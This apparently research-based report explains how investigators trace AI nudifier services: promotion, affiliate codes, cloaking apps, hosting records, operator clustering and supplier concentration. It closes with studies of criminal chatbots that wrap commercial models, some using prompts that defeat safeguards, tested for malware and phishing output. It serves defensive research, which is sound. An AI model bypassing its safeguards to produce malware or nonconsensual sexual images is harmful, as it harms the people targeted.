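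Promoters also manipulate search results. Between August and October 2025, Graphika found PDFs advertising nudifiers and other sexual AI services on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School and state agencies in California and New York. Each PDF had a "try" button that led to the service. Search engines tend to treat such websites as trustworthy, which is very likely why the spammers chose them. Graphika also found 54 public conversations on the AI platform Blackbox.ai in which someone had asked for promotional articles "ready to rank on Google". Of these, 22 promoted the same nudifier, and some of the prompts asked for an article about teenage safety, and the article linked to the service.

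Sellers of illicit medicines did much the same 15 years earlier. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, ran 218 drug-related searches every day for nine months. About a third of the results were hacked websites, more than 7,000 in all, that redirected searchers to a few hundred pharmacies. Hacked sites with a high search ranking or a university address stayed infected longest.

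The hacked pages redirected visitors based on the referrer. Someone who arrived from a search for a drug went to a pharmacy, while someone who typed in the address, as the site's owner might, saw the normal page. The researchers therefore had to arrive as searchers did to find the redirection. They estimated the conversion rate from web search to sale at 0.3 to 3 per cent. The range is wide because they could observe the search results but had to estimate both the traffic and the sales.

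### Promoters who work for commission

Many of the ranking articles and videos are part of an affiliate programme. An affiliate's link usually contains a code that identifies the affiliate. The service stores the code when a visitor arrives and credits the affiliate if the visitor pays. Researchers can collect these links from posts and articles and group them by code. If 50 accounts use the same code, they probably work for the same affiliate.

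Investigators can use referral codes to identify promoters who hope to be paid, but not to count the sales those promoters made. A customer may copy the address without the code, and a link-shortening service hides the code until someone follows the link. One promoter can also hold several codes, so the number of codes may exceed the number of promoters.

At least 12 of the 181 sites on ISD's list had pages for recruiting affiliates in their sitemaps (machine-readable lists of a site's pages), and others mentioned an affiliate programme elsewhere. The operator of one programme claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40 per cent of each sale, with weekly payments in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. If that is true, affiliates have brought the service at least $6.5 million in sales. Graphika could not verify a $2.6 million claim by a prominent nudifier,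 and operators publish such figures to attract more affiliates, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The claim is better evidence that the service depends on affiliates than of how much it earns.

Some customers also promote the services they use. ISD found a Telegram bot that offered users money for inviting others, and TikTok accounts whose owners said they received free credits for each video they posted. A video that looks like an ordinary user's recommendation may therefore be an advertisement.

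Discount codes might help researchers where referrers fail, because a code entered at checkout identifies the promotion the customer saw. In February and March 2026, Graphika found 25 YouTube channels with videos about "Undress AI" discount codes or modified phone apps. Some directed viewers to ordinary coupon websites, where the discount offers often led directly to a nudifier. Graphika could not establish whether the channel operators worked for the services. Since YouTube is the largest social media source in ISD's table, researchers should collect these codes and compare them across channels.

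### Promotional accounts and closed groups

Monitoring tools search public posts for keywords and web links. On X, ISD's tools found 5,745 web links to commercial nudifiers between December 2025 and March 2026, more than four-fifths of them to two sites. At least five coordinated accounts promoted one site in 1,131 posts.

A much larger campaign has run on X since April 2025. Graphika counted about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, that had posted more than 74,000 times by the end of February 2026 to promote one nudifier. It identified the accounts by their posts, which followed one of 16 templates. The posts opened by calling the tool "insane" or something similar and ended with three hashtags. ISD counted just over 7,000 posts from 3,674 accounts between November 2025 and April 2026 in what looks like the same campaign. The two counts cover different periods, and a search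 for fixed phrases finds only the accounts that still use them.

It is unclear how many customers this posting brings in. Patane found that the ten busiest accounts had few or no followers and that their posts got almost no response. ISD found that promotional posts with a video drew 891 reactions on average, compared with 21 for text-only posts, and that the most successful drew more than 33,500. A few popular videos may therefore account for more of the 1.3 million visits from X than tens of thousands of spam posts, but neither organisation could connect a particular post to a visit.

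Monitoring tools cannot read private groups at all. ISD's collection of more than 100,000 posts contained 525 from Telegram, fewer than the 932 from the Russian network VK, which puts Telegram near the bottom by post count. But ISD's separate survey of Telegram found at least 36 bots that make nude images inside the app, and two public channels with about 74,000 members each. The tools also cannot read WhatsApp conversations, most Discord servers or private Facebook groups, and ISD warns that the low counts for these platforms reflect its access, not their activity.

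The traffic estimates also exclude Telegram bots. Customers can find a bot, pay and receive the image without opening a website, so the 161 million visits may not include them. If operators have moved some of their business to bots, a fall in web traffic will look like a fall in demand.

### From advertisement to sale

Paid advertising leaves a better public record in Meta's advertising library, which researchers can search by keyword or by the page that bought an advertisement. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports more than 25,000 nudifier advertisements in 2025. Its latest audit, covering the period from 4 December, found 4,431 advertisements that pointed to only 13 websites and six apps.

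Keyword searches miss many advertisements for nudifiers. Graphika found that advertisers had largely stopped using words such as "undress" and instead promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos, next to pictures of women with blurred or blacked-out bodies. Researchers can find more by starting with known domains and pages and looking for others like them. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Indicator reports that at least 5,909 of the advertisements promoted domains or publishers it had already documented. Graphika linked the pages in one Facebook network by a shared phone number and a stock photograph. The network advertised four different nudifiers, so it may be a business that sells promotion to any operator.

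The library can also lead to larger intermediaries. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* connects a network of Facebook pages to GatherOne, a Chinese advertising firm that is one of Meta's main partners in that market. According to The Next Web's summary of the report (2026), 210 pages ran about 30,800 advertisements for face-swapping and AI tools, and 43 of those pages ran more than 7,600 advertisements for nudifiers. An agency of that size supplies many services at once, so it is worth finding even though the advertisements name only the pages.

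But the library does not show how many people clicked on a nudifier's advertisement or went on to pay. Some of the advertisements that Indicator followed led to services that failed to produce the promised nudes, probably because they were scams imitating real nudifiers. Counting advertisements therefore overstates the number of working services.

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues counted every step from advertisement to checkout by taking over part of Storm, a botnet that sent spam for an online pharmacy. Their machines relayed the botnet's instructions and changed the links in the emails to lead to a copy of the pharmacy that the team controlled. The team sent no extra spam, because the emails would have gone out anyway. The copied pharmacy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and returned an error at checkout, before anyone could enter card details.

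Over 26 days the botnet tried to send almost 350 million of these emails, and the receiving mail servers accepted about 83 million. The emails brought 10,522 visits to the shop, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails the botnet tried to send, or one for every 376 visits. The researchers could not know whether all 28 would have completed the payment.

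The conversion rate is about 0.000008 per cent when measured from the email and 0.27 per cent when measured from the visit. A researcher who knows only how many advertisements a nudifier ran cannot work out its sales, because the share of people who respond can vary enormously. Visits are a much better starting point, which is why revenue estimates such as the one of up to $36 million a year in Mantzarlis (2025), *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, rely on traffic.

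Visitors also differ in what they want. The searchers in the 2011 pharmacy study had typed in the name of a drug, and the lowest estimate of their purchase rate, 0.3 per cent, is slightly above the rate for people who had clicked on spam. The quarter of nudifier visits that come from search may likewise be worth more to operators than the same number from advertisements, although nobody outside the trade has measured this.

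Repeating *Spamalytics* with nudifiers would be difficult. A decoy site would have to turn visitors away before they could upload a photograph, or the researchers would collect pictures of intended victims. The site could record clicks and which plans visitors chose, but it could not observe customers using the service.

### The apps that hid their purpose

Cloaking can defeat all these methods, because they assume that a researcher who opens a service sees what customers see. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (June 2025) described an app whose social media advertisements offered nude images of real women, while the app itself presented a different service.

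WIRED reported the largest known case in November 2026, based on work by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit research group. Bouchaud found more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and similar everyday tools. One of them, Viefur, sold pet portraits and charged about $4 for 130 digital coins. According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), each app contacted a server when someone downloaded it, and sent the user's language, a unique identifier and where the user had come from. The server then chose which version to show. In the explicit version, customers could upload a photograph of somebody else and insert it into dozens of pornographic templates.

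One trigger for showing an app's hidden sexual-image tool appears to be a click on an associated advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. Patel (2026) notes in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* that the researchers did not establish every condition. The clearest evidence is a comparison from Bouchaud's report, which 林承志 (2026) describes in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能*. Bouchaud examined the code of a Google Play app for trying out hairstyles and clothes. People who installed it from the store in the usual way got the hairstyle editor, while those who came from a Meta advertisement could get a web page, loaded inside the same app, for making sexual images.

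The researchers found the network because they began with the advertisements and followed the web links. They identified more than 84,000 matching advertisements since January 2026 and 444 app records, though the apps were never all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. A search for "nudify", like the one ISD ran in June without result, would probably not have found a pet portrait app.

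The 27 apps on Google Play had more than 350,000 downloads between them. That total includes anyone who found an app by browsing the store and saw only the harmless version, so it is not a count of nudifier customers.

Apple described a different trick in a statement that appears in Gangwar (2026), *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App*. The company said that the apps had followed its rules at the time of review and that the developers had later replaced the website from which the apps drew their content. Bouchaud, by contrast, describes a server that treats users differently on the same day. An operator can do both, so a single inspection can miss the hidden service for either reason.

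So a researcher has to arrive as a customer would. The researcher taps an advertisement in an ordinary Facebook or Instagram feed, goes through to the store and installs the app on a phone that the operator has never seen. Opening the same advertisement from Meta's library may not be enough, because the visit may lack the tag that marks it as a paid click. The researcher also installs the app on a second clean phone, this time through a store search. If the two phones show different services, the app is cloaking based on the route the user took.

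Other conditions, such as location, need the same treatment, one at a time. iDrop News' *Apple Is Losing the Battle against Deepfake AI Image Apps* describes apps that showed a harmless version to anyone near Apple's offices in California, using code that developers could copy. Testing two routes, three countries and two kinds of phone takes 12 installations, and adding a second language makes it 24. The server also receives an identifier for each user and could use it to recognise a returning device or to choose at random which version to show, so each combination needs more than one attempt, preferably on different days.

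Graphika found advertised domains whose source code suggested that they showed automated checkers a harmless page and sent people to the real one. A researcher can make a similar comparison by opening such a domain from the advertisement, then by typing the address, then with an automated program, and saving what appears each time. The same method would also have exposed the hacked pharmacy pages of 2011.

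A difference between the screens on two phones proves that the operator is cloaking, but harmless screens under all 24 combinations don't rule it out, because an untested combination could trigger the hidden version. Researchers should therefore publish the conditions they tried along with the result.

Testers can stop at the first screen, where the templates and prices are already visible, so nobody has to upload a picture or pay. Collecting the advertisements could expose researchers to AI-generated child abuse material, which WIRED has reported in hundreds of advertisements on Meta's platforms. A team that plans to scroll through feeds looking for nudifiers therefore needs legal advice and an agreed way to report what it finds before it starts.

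## Identifying hosts, domains and common operators

A researcher who has got past the cloaking knows what a service sells, but not who runs it or which companies keep it online. Researchers can partly answer both questions from public technical records, which cost little or nothing to collect. Collecting most of these records doesn't alert the operator. However, they seldom contain the operator's real name, and several are easy to misread.

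### The records for one site

Anyone can look up a domain's registration record through a public service called WHOIS or its replacement, RDAP. The record shows the registrar, the date the domain was bought and, in principle, the buyer's contact details. Most operators hide those details with a privacy service, which puts its own name and address in the record. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found such protection on 144 of its 181 nudifier domains, or 80 per cent. Many registrars switch it on by default, so it is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the other 37 records may contain invented names. The purchase date is more useful, because a site that advertises years of experience on a domain bought last month is probably new or has recently lost an older domain.

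The domain name system (DNS) translates a domain into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. DNS records also list the site's name servers, the machines that answer these lookups, and the company that handles its email. A name server's operator is easy to recognise from the server's name. *Who controls the Internet?* (2023), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, matches the label "domaincontrol" to GoDaddy and "registrar-servers" to Namecheap. Some security firms also keep a history of DNS lookups, called passive DNS, so a researcher can find the addresses a domain used last year.

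Each IP address belongs to a network with a publicly listed owner. If a site has no content delivery network (CDN), that owner is usually the hosting company or the firm it rents from. If it has one, the lookup returns the CDN's address and doesn't identify the host. *Cloudflare hides the hosting company*, an analysis by the web data firm Dataprovider, found more than 560,000 domains at WordPress hosting firms such as WP Engine and Kinsta that all appeared to be hosted by Cloudflare.

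Cloudflare sells hosting, content delivery and protection against denial-of-service attacks, so knowing that a site uses Cloudflare doesn't identify the service it receives. *Bad Gateway*, a study of extremist websites by the American anti-hate organisation ADL, distinguishes suppliers by what a site loses without them. Without a host, its content disappears; without a content delivery network (CDN), a busy site may become slow; and without attack protection, anyone can knock it offline. Cloudflare supplied content delivery and attack protection to 104 of ISD's sites, but this doesn't establish where those sites keep their files.

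Researchers can sometimes find the real host of a site behind a CDN. Passive DNS records may contain the address the site used before the operator added the CDN. The operator may also have put only the main site behind the CDN, so that a subdomain for email or uploads still leads to the original server. Researchers can look for both in existing databases. Probing the operator's servers directly is a higher level of engagement and needs legal advice.

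A TLS certificate lets a browser encrypt its connection and check that it has reached the right domain. It lists the issuer, the validity dates and every domain it covers. Public logs list nearly all new certificates, so a researcher can search them for a nudifier's domain and find a test version of the site, an administration page or a sister site on the same certificate. The issuer's name is less useful. Google issued the certificates for 58 per cent of ISD's sites and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, for 31 per cent, and both issue them free and automatically with hardly any identity checks. Cloudflare obtains certificates for its customers, often from Google, so Google's 58 per cent and Cloudflare's 58 per cent probably cover many of the same sites.

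Before sending a page, a server sends a few technical lines, called headers, which often name the CDN and the software. The most common combination on ISD's list was Next.js, React and Node.js, all free tools, behind Cloudflare. An operator who loses a domain can quickly put such a site back online under a new one.

The page's source code also lists the scripts it loads. Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing advertising and visitor statistics, was on 93 of the 181 sites. The account identifier inside the script is much more useful for finding the operator than the script's presence, because two sites that send their statistics to the same account probably have the same owner. Sign-in buttons can connect sites in the same way, because the web link behind each button contains an identifier that the developer obtained from Google or another sign-in company. That company can see who registered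 the identifier, but outsiders can only see whether two sites use the same one.

The contact page and terms of service come last because they are the easiest for an operator to invent, though they may contain a company name. ISD's clearest example is one of the busiest nudifiers, whose operator had registered a company in England, at a residential address in Norwich, and also in Belize. The terms of service were under Estonian law. One entity collected the customers' money and another provided the service. ISD argues that the English company makes it easier to get payment processing, Belize keeps the ownership secret, and Estonia has convenient rules for digital businesses. That is plausible, but the records don't show the reasons for the arrangement, and the Norwich address could belong to someone who only lent it.

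ISD identified 14 corporate entities across its sample of 181 sites, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It found none that kept to a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership, which it interprets as deliberate evasion of regulators. However, 14 is a small number for that many sites, and an operator who publishes a company name may do so because a payment firm requires one. The sites that publish no company name could belong to complex companies or to individuals.

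### Grouping sites by operator

An operator with ten domains can lose one and stay in business, and counting each domain as a separate operator overstates how many operators there are. Researchers therefore compare records across sites and group sites with matching traces into operator clusters.

Researchers often link sites by their favicon, the small picture on a browser tab. A hash function turns the image file into a short code, which is the same for identical files but changes if even one pixel does. Some search engines scan the whole internet and store these codes, so a researcher can enter one and get a list of other sites with the same icon. This usually works for sites behind a CDN too, because the CDN passes the icon on to every visitor.

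Sites with identical icons don't always have a common operator. Next.js, the most common framework on ISD's list, gives every new project a standard icon, so two unrelated operators who don't replace it will have the same favicon hash. Imitators also copy the icons of well-known nudifiers. The researcher should therefore check how common each trace is on the wider web. If an icon appears on only 12 sites and all 12 are nudifiers, the match is strong evidence of a common operator, but if it appears on 200,000 sites, the match is not useful evidence.

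| Shared trace | How unrelated sites can come to share it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A CDN or hosting platform puts many customers on one address | Count the other sites at that address |
| Favicon | Templates come with a standard icon, and imitators copy a known brand | Search the wider web for the same icon |
| Tracking or sign-in identifier | Someone copies a page's code and leaves the identifier in | See which site used it first, and whether the others work |
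| Support email address | A firm that sells ready-made sites answers its buyers' customers | Compare the companies in the terms of service |
| Company name | People copy legal text from other sites | Look the company up in the official register |

ISD applied several of these methods in its closer examination of 28 sites, chosen for their relatively high traffic. Favicon hashes alone produced at least 12 clusters of more than one domain. Shared IP addresses produced five more clusters, shared contact emails produced five matches, and the terms of service confirmed a common company in three cases. These counts can't be added up to 25 operators, because an email match may involve two sites that the favicons had already linked.

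The 12 clusters must also include domains beyond the 28 sites. Each cluster has at least two domains, and ISD describes one group of nine domains that share an icon and an IP address. Even if that group is one of the 12, the total is at least 11 × 2 + 9 = 31 domains. The 28 sites are better understood as starting points from which the analysts found sister sites.

The group of nine is good evidence of a common operator, because two traces link the sites and an operator can change either one without changing the other. ISD's other large group, ten domains on one address at the hosting platform Vercel, is much weaker evidence. Vercel directs customers who use their own domains to a small set of common addresses, so ten unrelated customers could easily share one. ISD found that one site's pricing page redirected to another site in the group, which links those two but is little evidence about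 the other eight.

Careless matching does most damage when researchers join matches into chains. Suppose site A shares an icon with B, B shares an email address with C, and C shares an IP address with D. A program that joins every match puts all four in one cluster. If C and D share only a CDN address, the program has wrongly added D and everything linked to it, so one bad match can merge two large, unrelated groups. A careful study leaves out CDN addresses, requires two separate traces before merging sites, and publishes the traces behind each merger so that others can undo it.

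Correctly matched sites can still have different owners. Gibson and colleagues found that some nudifiers let buyers launch sites under their own names, and those sites may share scripts, icons and a support desk while their profits go to different people. The company behind the platform is probably the better target for someone who wants to cut off the supply, but an estimate of how many people earn money from the trade should count the sites' owners separately. The study has to choose one meaning of "operator" and use it throughout.

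Sound traces can link operations that look unrelated. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, began with one deepfake campaign for an investment scheme called Quantum AI. By following its infrastructure, the team found several more campaigns by the same group, in other languages and with other public figures. A search for similar videos would have missed them because their themes were completely different. In one of ISD's clusters, a single operator runs a flagship nudifier, a second site with a similar name, and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at a different audience by gender or sexual orientation.

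Payment accounts can link sites whose pages have nothing in common. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced payments for Clothoff, a popular nudifier, to accounts on a video game marketplace.

Clustering finds only operators who were careless or didn't mind being linked to their other sites. Someone who buys each domain separately and uses a new icon and email address every time will look like a different person each time. Any count of clusters is therefore a minimum, and ISD rightly writes "at least 12".

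### Measuring concentration

ISD concludes that the nudifier trade depends on a narrow group of suppliers. Economists measure this kind of dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. The index is 1 if one supplier serves every site, and 0.1 if ten suppliers each serve a tenth of the sites (10 × 0.1² = 0.1).

For delivery and front-end hosting, ISD's 181 sites give:

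Cloudflare: 104 / 181 = 0.575, and 0.575² = 0.330

Vercel: 28 / 181 = 0.155, and 0.155² = 0.024

Sum: about 0.35

The other 49 sites hardly change this. If each had its own supplier, they would add less than 0.002 to the index. If they used as few suppliers as possible, none of them larger than Vercel, they would add just under 0.04. The full index is therefore between 0.36 and 0.39. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration, a little under three.

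Registrars are more spread out. Namecheap registered 65 of the domains, or 36 per cent, GoDaddy and Cloudflare's own registrar about 12 per cent each, and Hostinger 3 per cent:

0.359² + 0.12² + 0.12² + 0.03² = 0.129 + 0.014 + 0.014 + 0.001 = about 0.16

That corresponds to about six registrars of equal size. Whether a concentrated link is also a chokepoint depends on how easily operators can replace the supplier, which the index does not measure.

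Leaving out sites with missing data can raise measured concentration. If the 27 sites that did not respond properly to ISD's automated survey are all among the 49 without a named supplier, excluding them cuts the sample to 154 and raises Cloudflare's share to 68 per cent and the index to about 0.49. A study should therefore report both how many sites it examined and how many had an identified supplier.

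The index also depends on what the researcher counts. The busiest site on ISD's list had about 22 per cent of all monthly visitors, but ISD does not name its supplier. Assuming the remaining visitors are spread evenly over the other 180 sites, Cloudflare would serve 67 per cent of all visitors if the busiest site is behind Cloudflare and 45 per cent if it isn't.

Counting by operator means treating each cluster as one customer. Merging the nine domains that share an icon and address leaves 173 customers. The shared address means the nine have one supplier, which could be Cloudflare or another company.

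| What counts as one unit | Assumption | Cloudflare's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | None | 57% | 0.35 |
| Visitor | Busiest site uses Cloudflare | 67% | 0.46 |
| Visitor | Busiest site uses a supplier that serves no other site on the list | 45% | 0.27 |
| Operator | The nine-domain group uses Cloudflare | 55% | 0.33 |
| Operator | The nine-domain group uses neither Cloudflare nor Vercel | 60% | 0.39 |

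One site can move the traffic figure from 0.27 to 0.46, so researchers have good reason to look up the suppliers of the largest sites by hand. Of ten leading nudifiers in the Indicator data, only five used Cloudflare in October 2025. This suggests that the lower figures are at least possible, but ten sites from a different list are too few to settle the question.

Counting by operator seems to change little, but only because so few clusters are known in detail. Analysts examined only the 28 sites by hand, and the other 153 may contain many unnoticed clusters. If, hypothetically, the 104 Cloudflare sites belonged to 40 operators and every other site had its own operator, Cloudflare would serve 40 of 117 operators, or 34 per cent, and the index would fall to about 0.17.

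Each count suits a different purpose. A supplier estimating how many accounts it would have to review needs the number of sites. Someone trying to reduce the number of victims should count by traffic, since a site with nine million visitors probably does more harm than one with nine thousand. The operator count shows how many businesses would have to find a new supplier.

An index of 0.35 also means little without a comparison, because much of the ordinary web relies on the same firms. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that Cloudflare and Amazon together hosted over 30 per cent of popular domains. Shopifreaks' *US infrastructure vendors serve most European company websites* (2026) gives newer figures from the tracking firm CipherCue, which found that the share of company websites behind Cloudflare ranged from 15 per cent in Poland to 37 per cent in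 the Netherlands. Cloudflare's 57 per cent share among nudifiers is well above even the Dutch figure.

Cloudflare is also popular with misinformation sites. Han, Kumar and Durumeric, in *On the Infrastructure Providers that Support Misinformation Websites*, found that it protected 34.3 per cent of 440 such sites against denial-of-service attacks, but only 17.9 per cent of the mainstream sites they examined. This comparison is better than the one between nudifiers and Dutch companies, because one team studied both groups in the same way. A similar study of nudifiers would pair them with lawful image editors of about the same age and size. Without one, it's hard to know how much of Cloudflare's share among nudifiers comes from the nature of the business and how much from the habits of small web developers.

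### Sites that make the images and sites that host them

The review of 85 nudifiers for Indicator is consistent with ISD's result. It found that 62 sites (73 per cent) used Amazon or Cloudflare, and that Google's sign-in worked on more than 60 per cent. The 73 per cent is not comparable with ISD's 57 per cent for Cloudflare because it covers two companies. Mantzarlis based it on the sites' source code, so a site that ran elsewhere could count as using Amazon if it loaded a picture from Amazon's storage. The combined figure also cannot be used to calculate a concentration index, because 62 sites at one company would be far more concentrated than 31 at each.

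Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale studied a different group of sites in *The Backbone of Abuse* (*Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, September 2026). These sites publish finished images, mostly of female celebrities, and do not necessarily generate any. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports that the team collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts and identified 88 sites that hosted AI-made sexual images of people who had not consented. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) adds that 38 of the 88 were dedicated to such images. The other 50 also carried different material, so the 38 are the better comparison with nudifiers.

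The paper's percentages are shares of all the supplier identifications, and some sites had several suppliers. Cloudflare made up 34 of 54 identifications for content delivery, or 63 per cent. If each of those 34 belongs to a different site, Cloudflare delivered content for 34 of the 38 sites, or 89 per cent, which is the figure to compare with ISD's 57 per cent. Cloudflare also made up 33 of 43 identifications for hosting, but some of those may be sites whose real host is hidden behind Cloudflare's CDN, as with the WordPress firms in Dataprovider's data.

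The two kinds of site use some of the same suppliers. Namecheap registered 13 of the 38 dedicated image sites, or 34 per cent, close to the share among ISD's nudifiers. Google issued certificates for 31 of the 38. The two kinds differ mainly in how they earn money. Google accounted for 20 of the 40 identifications of advertising services on the image sites, which suggests that many of them earn their money from advertisements. Nudifiers charge their customers and need accounts to track credits, so Google matters to them more for sign-in. Action against the sites' Google advertising accounts would therefore affect the image sites more, while withdrawing Google sign-in would mainly affect the nudifiers.

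*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited how 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union appeared in sexual deepfakes. It found "gateway" pages that showed politicians' biographical details and ordinary photographs and linked directly to nudifiers, so a visitor could make a fake nude of a politician in a few clicks. The owner of such a page might be a nudifier's affiliate or its operator. Comparing the page's favicon and tracking identifiers with the nudifier's would help to tell which.

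*The Backbone of Abuse* identified WordPress as the content management system, the software for editing and publishing pages, on most of the dedicated sites for which it found one. A WordPress spokesperson objected, telling Cole that WordPress is open-source software anyone can install and that the project has no control over independent sites. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a separate service run by the company Automattic, does host websites. Both statements are true, and the name in a page's source code doesn't show whether a site uses the hosted service or only the free software. A map of suppliers should list only companies that could withdraw what they supply, so free software belongs in a separate column.

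Google, by contrast, said it could not investigate without the specific domains. Researchers who leave the names out of their publications can still send each supplier a private list of the domains it serves, with the records and the date they collected them.

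## Finding the models and computing power behind a service

Domain and hosting records reveal little about the model a service uses or the computers that run it. The parcel from Pharmacy Express carried its supplier's postal markings, but an AI service delivers its text or picture on the same page where the customer ordered it, so often only the operator knows which model and computers produced it.

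### Four sources of a backend model

An operator can open an ordinary account with a company such as OpenAI and put a new name and web page in front of that company's model. Developers call this a wrapper. Some criminal wrappers add prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. An operator can also reach the same models through stolen API keys or a reseller, so that somebody else pays the bill.

Other operators don't use the model companies' services. Some download an open-weight model, whose makers have published its trained parameters, and run it on rented machines. Others buy finished text or images from a third party that runs a model for several brands, each of which contributes only a name, a page and customers.

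| Source | What the operator pays for | Who could end the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a commercial model | Usage, at the company's price | The model company, by closing the account |
| Stolen or resold access | The reseller's fee, or nothing | The model company or the key's owner, by cancelling the key |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Machine time | The company that rents out the machines |
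| Ready-made generation | The third party's fee | The third party, or whoever supplies it |

The evidence is weakest for services that buy ready-made generation from a supplier. Gibson and colleagues found five nudifiers that sell access through an API, as such a supplier would, but they did not trace the buyers. If ten brands bought from one supplier, shutting down nine of them would leave the supplier in business.

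### How outsiders identify a model

Most of the public evidence on backend models comes from two studies led by Zilong Lin. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) examined the 212 criminal chatbots mentioned earlier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) looked at models without safeguards and the applications that use them.

The seller's own claim about which model a service uses is the easiest evidence to collect and the least reliable. The owner of a wrapper has a reason to hide the model, since its maker might close the account and customers might buy from the maker directly. A reseller of commercial access has a reason to name an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three resellers against the official services they claimed to offer. The outputs often differed, and for some models the evidence suggested that the reseller had supplied a different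 model from the one it named.

Network traffic sometimes reveals which model a service uses. In the traffic between a browser and EscapeGPT, one of the 212 chatbots, the 2024 team saw a setting that named OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Error messages can also give clues. When Microsoft's Azure cloud blocks a harmful request to an OpenAI model, its reply contains a label for the content filter, and a poorly built wrapper may pass that reply on unchanged. But a reply in OpenAI's format is weak evidence, because other developers copy the format. A chatbot's answer to the question of which model it is is even weaker evidence, since the seller can instruct it what to answer.

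Page code and network calls are better evidence. A researcher can record every request a web page makes while in use and, if the seller supplies a program, can read its code. The 2025 study identified the models behind 30 of 52 applications through this kind of monitoring, and the rest from settings pages and users' discussions. The method fails if the site's own server contacts the model, because the researcher then sees only messages to the site. The study started with 188 applications and found backend models for 65. The other 123 probably include those run by more careful operators, so the 65 are not a fair sample.

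Researchers can also identify the model behind a service by comparing its outputs with those of known models. The 2024 team sent 20 requests for malicious code to each of six candidate models, making each request six times at each of 21 settings for how varied the answers are, for a total of 15,120 queries. The team trained a program on the responses to recognise each model's style, and in tests its precision and recall were both 0.87. The program matched three chatbots to models, and all three matches agreed with the other clues.

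That score may be too favourable. With only 20 requests, the program was probably trained and tested on answers to the same questions. It also had to choose one of six models, so it would have matched a chatbot running on a seventh to the most similar of the six. Checking a reseller is easier because the researcher can compare its answers with those of the official version of the model it claims to offer. Comparing the outputs of nudifiers raises difficulties because it requires generating images.

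The model's provider has the best evidence, because it sees the account, the request and the result. It can identify misuse of its own model with near certainty, but it knows little about services that use other companies' models, and it chooses what to publish. Some providers also label their output. Microsoft labels images made with its AI with Content Credentials, a record of origin stored inside the image file. Finding the record is good evidence of the source, but its absence doesn't rule that source out, because anyone can remove it.

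### What the 212 criminal chatbots ran on

Lin and colleagues describe their 2024 work as the first systematic study of malicious chatbots. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these offered a malicious chatbot, and they advertised 14 different services. The other 198 of the 212 services in the study were projects published on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can build a chatbot on a choice of models. The study is therefore mostly about openly available projects rather than a criminal market.

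To find the projects, the team searched both sites for 73 terms, filtered the results by their descriptions and asked each remaining chatbot for malware, phishing emails and scam pages. The team counted a project if its chatbot gave at least one usable answer in three attempts.

The 14 services for sale were harder to examine. The team obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by purchase. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and turned them away. The team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received them. The backends of some of the best-known brands thus remained unknown, and some of those brands may have had no product at all.

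Among the nine that did arrive, the team identified a model for seven:

| Service | Backend model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Source code |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Source code |
| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Its page on Poe |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, comparison of outputs |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Seller's claim, comparison of outputs |
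| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Seller's claim, comparison of outputs |

The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on prompts that defeat safeguards, and the study does not identify a model for either. For the 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, the hosting page listed the model, which was GPT-3.5 for 174 projects, Anthropic's Claude-instant for 14, GPT-4 for six, and Claude-2-100k and the open-weight Pygmalion-13B for two each. Together with Davinci-002, Davinci-003 and the Luna model, this makes eight models in total.

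Of the 198 projects, 180 (91 per cent) used OpenAI's models. Counted by company, this is extreme concentration, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.83, compared with 0.35 for delivery and front-end hosting among nudifiers. But the owners of these projects could choose only from the models that Poe and FlowGPT offered, so the figure describes those two websites in 2023 and is weak evidence about operators who choose freely.

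The paid services charged between $5 and $199, often per month, while one conventional computer worm on the same forums cost $399. Price was a poor guide to quality. When asked for malware, BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, gave code that would compile (turn into a working program) in 22 per cent of its answers, compared with 57 per cent for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

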